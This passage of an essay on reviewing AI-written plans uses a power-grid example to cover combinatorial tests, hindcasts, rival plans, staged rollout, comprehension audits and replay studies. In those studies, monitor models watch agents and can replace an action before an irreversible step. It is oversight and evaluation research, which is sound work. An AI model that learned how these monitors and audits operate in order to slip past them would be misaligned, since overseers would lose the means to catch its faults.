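The number of runs saved grows with the size of the plan. Kuhn and colleagues cover every combination of any three of ten on/off settings in 13 runs, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination of all ten. For a plan with 20 parts, eight runs can cover all 190 pairs. At one minute per run, that takes eight minutes, compared with more than three hours for checking each pair separately. When a run fails, though, the tester has to find which parts caused the failure.

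Testing every pair of parts can miss a failure that depends on more than two. Suppose the grid plan includes a second 130 MW battery. Six runs cover all pairs of the five parts. In one run nothing goes ahead, and the other five each leave out one part. None of these runs has a shortage, because at least one battery is present whenever the plant closes. But if both batteries are late, closing the plant and installing the heat pumps leaves the grid 70 MW short. This failure depends on four parts, and covering every set of four takes 16 of the 32 possible runs.

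Running tests is often easier than knowing what the right result should be, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. On the grid, a program can check whether supply meets demand. Programmers can also build such checks into the software itself, as executable interface conditions. Kuhn and colleagues cite work on smart cards in which this approach found 80% to 90% of errors. As with formal proofs, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as failure, so the hazard analysis has to come first.

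Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that testers who used combinatorial methods were more productive in every project compared, though one author worked for a company that sells tools for designing such tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that in several studies, tests covering sets of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but that this isn't guaranteed in general.

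### Compare it with other plans and with the past

A simulation built by the plan's author can repeat the author's mistakes. Climate modellers look for such mistakes in integrated assessment models by simulating past decades, checking old projections against later events, comparing models built by different teams and testing how sensitive the results are.

The IAM Consortium, an organisation of modelling teams, publishes criteria for screening individual scenarios. A scenario fails if it doesn't match historical data. It gets a warning if its next few years differ greatly from announced projects and market forecasts, or if it relies on something at a scale that would undermine other environmental goals. A reviewer could apply the same criteria to the grid plan. The plan's model should reproduce last winter's 1,000 MW peak, the battery's completion date should be plausible given how long similar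 projects take, and the batteries and heat pumps shouldn't cause serious harm elsewhere.

A hindcast, which tests a model against past data, is more informative when the model fails than when it passes. A model can match history for the wrong reasons, as climate models with flux corrections did. Researchers also found that an energy model called TIMER could broadly reproduce past demand for transport energy with several different combinations of parameters. A hindcast reveals little about conditions that haven't occurred before. A grid with few heat pumps has no record of how large numbers of them affect a battery on a cold night, so its operator would need data from a grid that already has many.

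Reviewers could give an AI system the facts that planners had at the start of an old project, ask it for a plan, and compare its forecasts with what happened. The project should be unpublished or have finished after the system's training ended, because otherwise the system may remember the outcome. This kind of test, called a hindcast, can check forecasts, but it usually can't show how a different plan would have turned out, because nobody carried that plan out.

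Rival plans are useful when no suitable past case exists. Other teams or AI systems would receive the same goal and facts without seeing the original plan. Suppose one rival keeps the old power plant on standby so that it can restart the grid after a blackout. The difference would alert reviewers that the original plan removes this service without replacing it, even if the original is better in every other way.

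A rival plan adds more when its planner's errors are independent of the original author's. If each planner overlooks a dependency between components 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the rival will catch 80% of the dependencies the original author missed. If they share so many assumptions that both miss a dependency 15% of the time, the rival will catch only a quarter of them. Disagreement between plans is therefore a good reason to investigate, but agreement between two copies of one AI system provides little reassurance. No direct evidence yet shows how often rival plans expose interactions in AI-written work.

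### Build the battery first and close the plant last

Carrying out a plan in stages tests it on the real system instead of a model. The order of the stages matters because the grid also has to be safe between them.

| Order | Margin after each stage, in MW |
|---|---|
| Battery, heat pumps, export, closure | 280, 180, 130, 10 |
| Closure, battery, heat pumps, export | 30, 160, 60, 10 |
| Closure, heat pumps, export, battery | 30, −70, −120, 10 |
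| Heat pumps, export, closure, battery | 50, 0, −120, 10 |

Every order of the steps ends with the same 10 MW surplus, but 10 of the 24 possible orders cause a shortage partway through. The plan's contracts already rule these out by requiring the battery to come before the closure. Closing the plant is the hardest step to reverse, so it also helps to do it last, when the operator knows the most about the other steps.

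Suppose the heat pumps use 5% more than planned and the battery delivers 5% less. After the first three stages, the operator measures a margin of 118.5 MW instead of the expected 130 MW. Closing the plant would remove 120 MW and leave the grid 1.5 MW short, so the operator can keep the plant open. A simulation could have predicted this only if someone had thought to combine the two errors. The operator needs just a measurement and a rule set in advance, such as closing the plant only if the margin is at least 120 MW.

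The operator would have to pay for both the plant and the battery for at least one winter. A mild winter might prove little, in which case the operator would have to estimate how much lower the margin would be in severe cold or wait another year.

Staging can't fully test an irreversible step, because the step's effects appear only afterward. The operator can come close by switching off the plant for a few winter weeks while keeping its staff and equipment ready. This would test the whole combination, including the closure, and could reveal services that nobody had listed. But a few weeks is too short to show slow effects, such as skilled workers leaving the region, and demolishing the plant can't be undone. For the demolition, the operator has to rely on the other tests or accept a larger margin.

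Some plans have no safe intermediate stage. A country that switches the side of the road people drive on has to switch everywhere at once, because a partial switch would be worse than either rule. Planners can't introduce such a change gradually, but they can rehearse it.

### Ask the people responsible to explain the plan

All these steps produce reports that somebody has to understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing that understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, as examiners do at a thesis defence. The staff could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. They would get too little notice to learn what they hadn't understood when they approved the work.

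The auditors would ask how the components work together, why the team designed them that way and how they could fail. If the team didn't understand something important, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem.

Bodkin and colleagues recommend auditing a sample. If a share *f* of projects would fail and the auditors choose *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

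1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a quarter of projects fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% fail, it takes 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent. Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but it can't show whether a particular unaudited plan is among the failures, so a plan to close a power plant would need its own audit.

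A team passes if at least one member can answer each question, so nobody has to understand everything. For a tightly coupled plan, that standard works only if the auditors ask how the proposals affect each other. The power engineer, the building engineer and the trader could each explain their own proposal well, but asking what happens if the battery is a year late would show whether any of them understood the whole plan.

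The case for audits rests partly on signs that people are reviewing code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects and found that by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code. Yet about 80% of the changes without detected AI use still received a formal human review, the same share as before. Fewer comments may mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that they are finding fewer problems. Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues say their grading standards need practical experience.

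### Replay an agent's mistakes

When an AI agent fails at a long task, people can check a reviewer's diagnosis by going back and correcting the mistake. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and adjusted stock. A second model read the record of a failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also replayed the agent's original action from the same point, as a placebo. The score was

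success rate after the correction − success rate after the placebo

The placebo matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. When the researchers chose steps at random and changed nothing, 28% of the new attempts succeeded.

The 62 failed runs had 66 steps on average. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points and the worst by 32, though the study was too small to rank them reliably. In five of the runs, no model repaired the failure. Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which one correction can't fix.

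They also tested live oversight, which is closer to what a plan needs before an irreversible step. Five models monitored runs, saw every refund, cancellation or other irreversible action before the agent took it, and could replace one action per run. Each model intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs that were going to fail and raised between one and eight false alarms on the 25 that were going to succeed. The models were better at detecting problems than fixing them, as their corrections raised success on the failing runs by only 31 to 46 points.

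A model could be good at explaining failures without being good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when it diagnosed finished runs but only 31, the lowest of the five models, when it supervised the same runs live. It often intervened early by making the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference between them.

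Replay could also measure interactions between corrections. Researchers could correct one mistake, then another, then both, and see whether correcting both helped more than the sum of the separate effects. Canale and Soulis allowed only one correction per run, so their results don't show whether corrections interact. They also studied only small models making unintentional mistakes in a single simulated business. Replay requires restoring the world exactly, which is possible for software but not for a city's power supply, except in a simulator.

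### An experiment on plan review

Researchers could test the value of whole-plan evaluation by planting faults in AI-generated plans. They would choose plans that a simulator can run, such as software changes or small power grids, and prepare three versions of each:

- a sound plan that includes a safeguard which looks useless alone
- a plan with a mistake in one part, which a specialist could find without seeing the rest
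- a plan with an interaction fault, in which every part passes alone but the simulator shows that the whole fails

Four groups of reviewers would judge the plans. In the first, each person would see a single part, and the plan would pass if every part passed. The second would work the same way but with interface conditions. The third would read the whole plan on paper, and the fourth would also have the simulator and follow the procedure above. Each group should have the same total time per plan, for example four people for 15 minutes each or one person for an hour.

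Reviewers who see one part without interface conditions should miss almost every interaction fault, since the researchers designed each part to pass. The useful comparison is between reviewers who see one part with its interface conditions and reviewers who see the whole plan. If these two groups approve 60% and 40% of the plans with interaction faults, about 95 independent verdicts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would take about 390 verdicts per group.

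The mistakes in single parts serve as a control. If reading the whole plan helps equally with both kinds of fault, the reviewers who read it may just be more careful or skilled. If it helps much more with interaction faults, that is probably because they can see how the parts fit together. Showing that the benefit is 20 points larger for interaction faults would take about 190 verdicts on each kind of fault in each group. The test also needs sound plans, because a group could catch every fault by rejecting everything.

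Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and they can't show how often AI systems make such mistakes. But natural faults could be slow to collect. When Canale and Soulis looked for repeatable failures by a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three candidates, and none recurred reliably when replayed. Researchers could therefore use planted faults for the main comparison and add natural ones as they find them.

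If interface conditions work almost as well as reading the whole plan, teams could keep dividing the work among specialists and spend their effort checking that the conditions are complete. If the simulator group does much better than the group that reads on paper, the priority would be to build simulators for the kinds of plans AI systems write most often.
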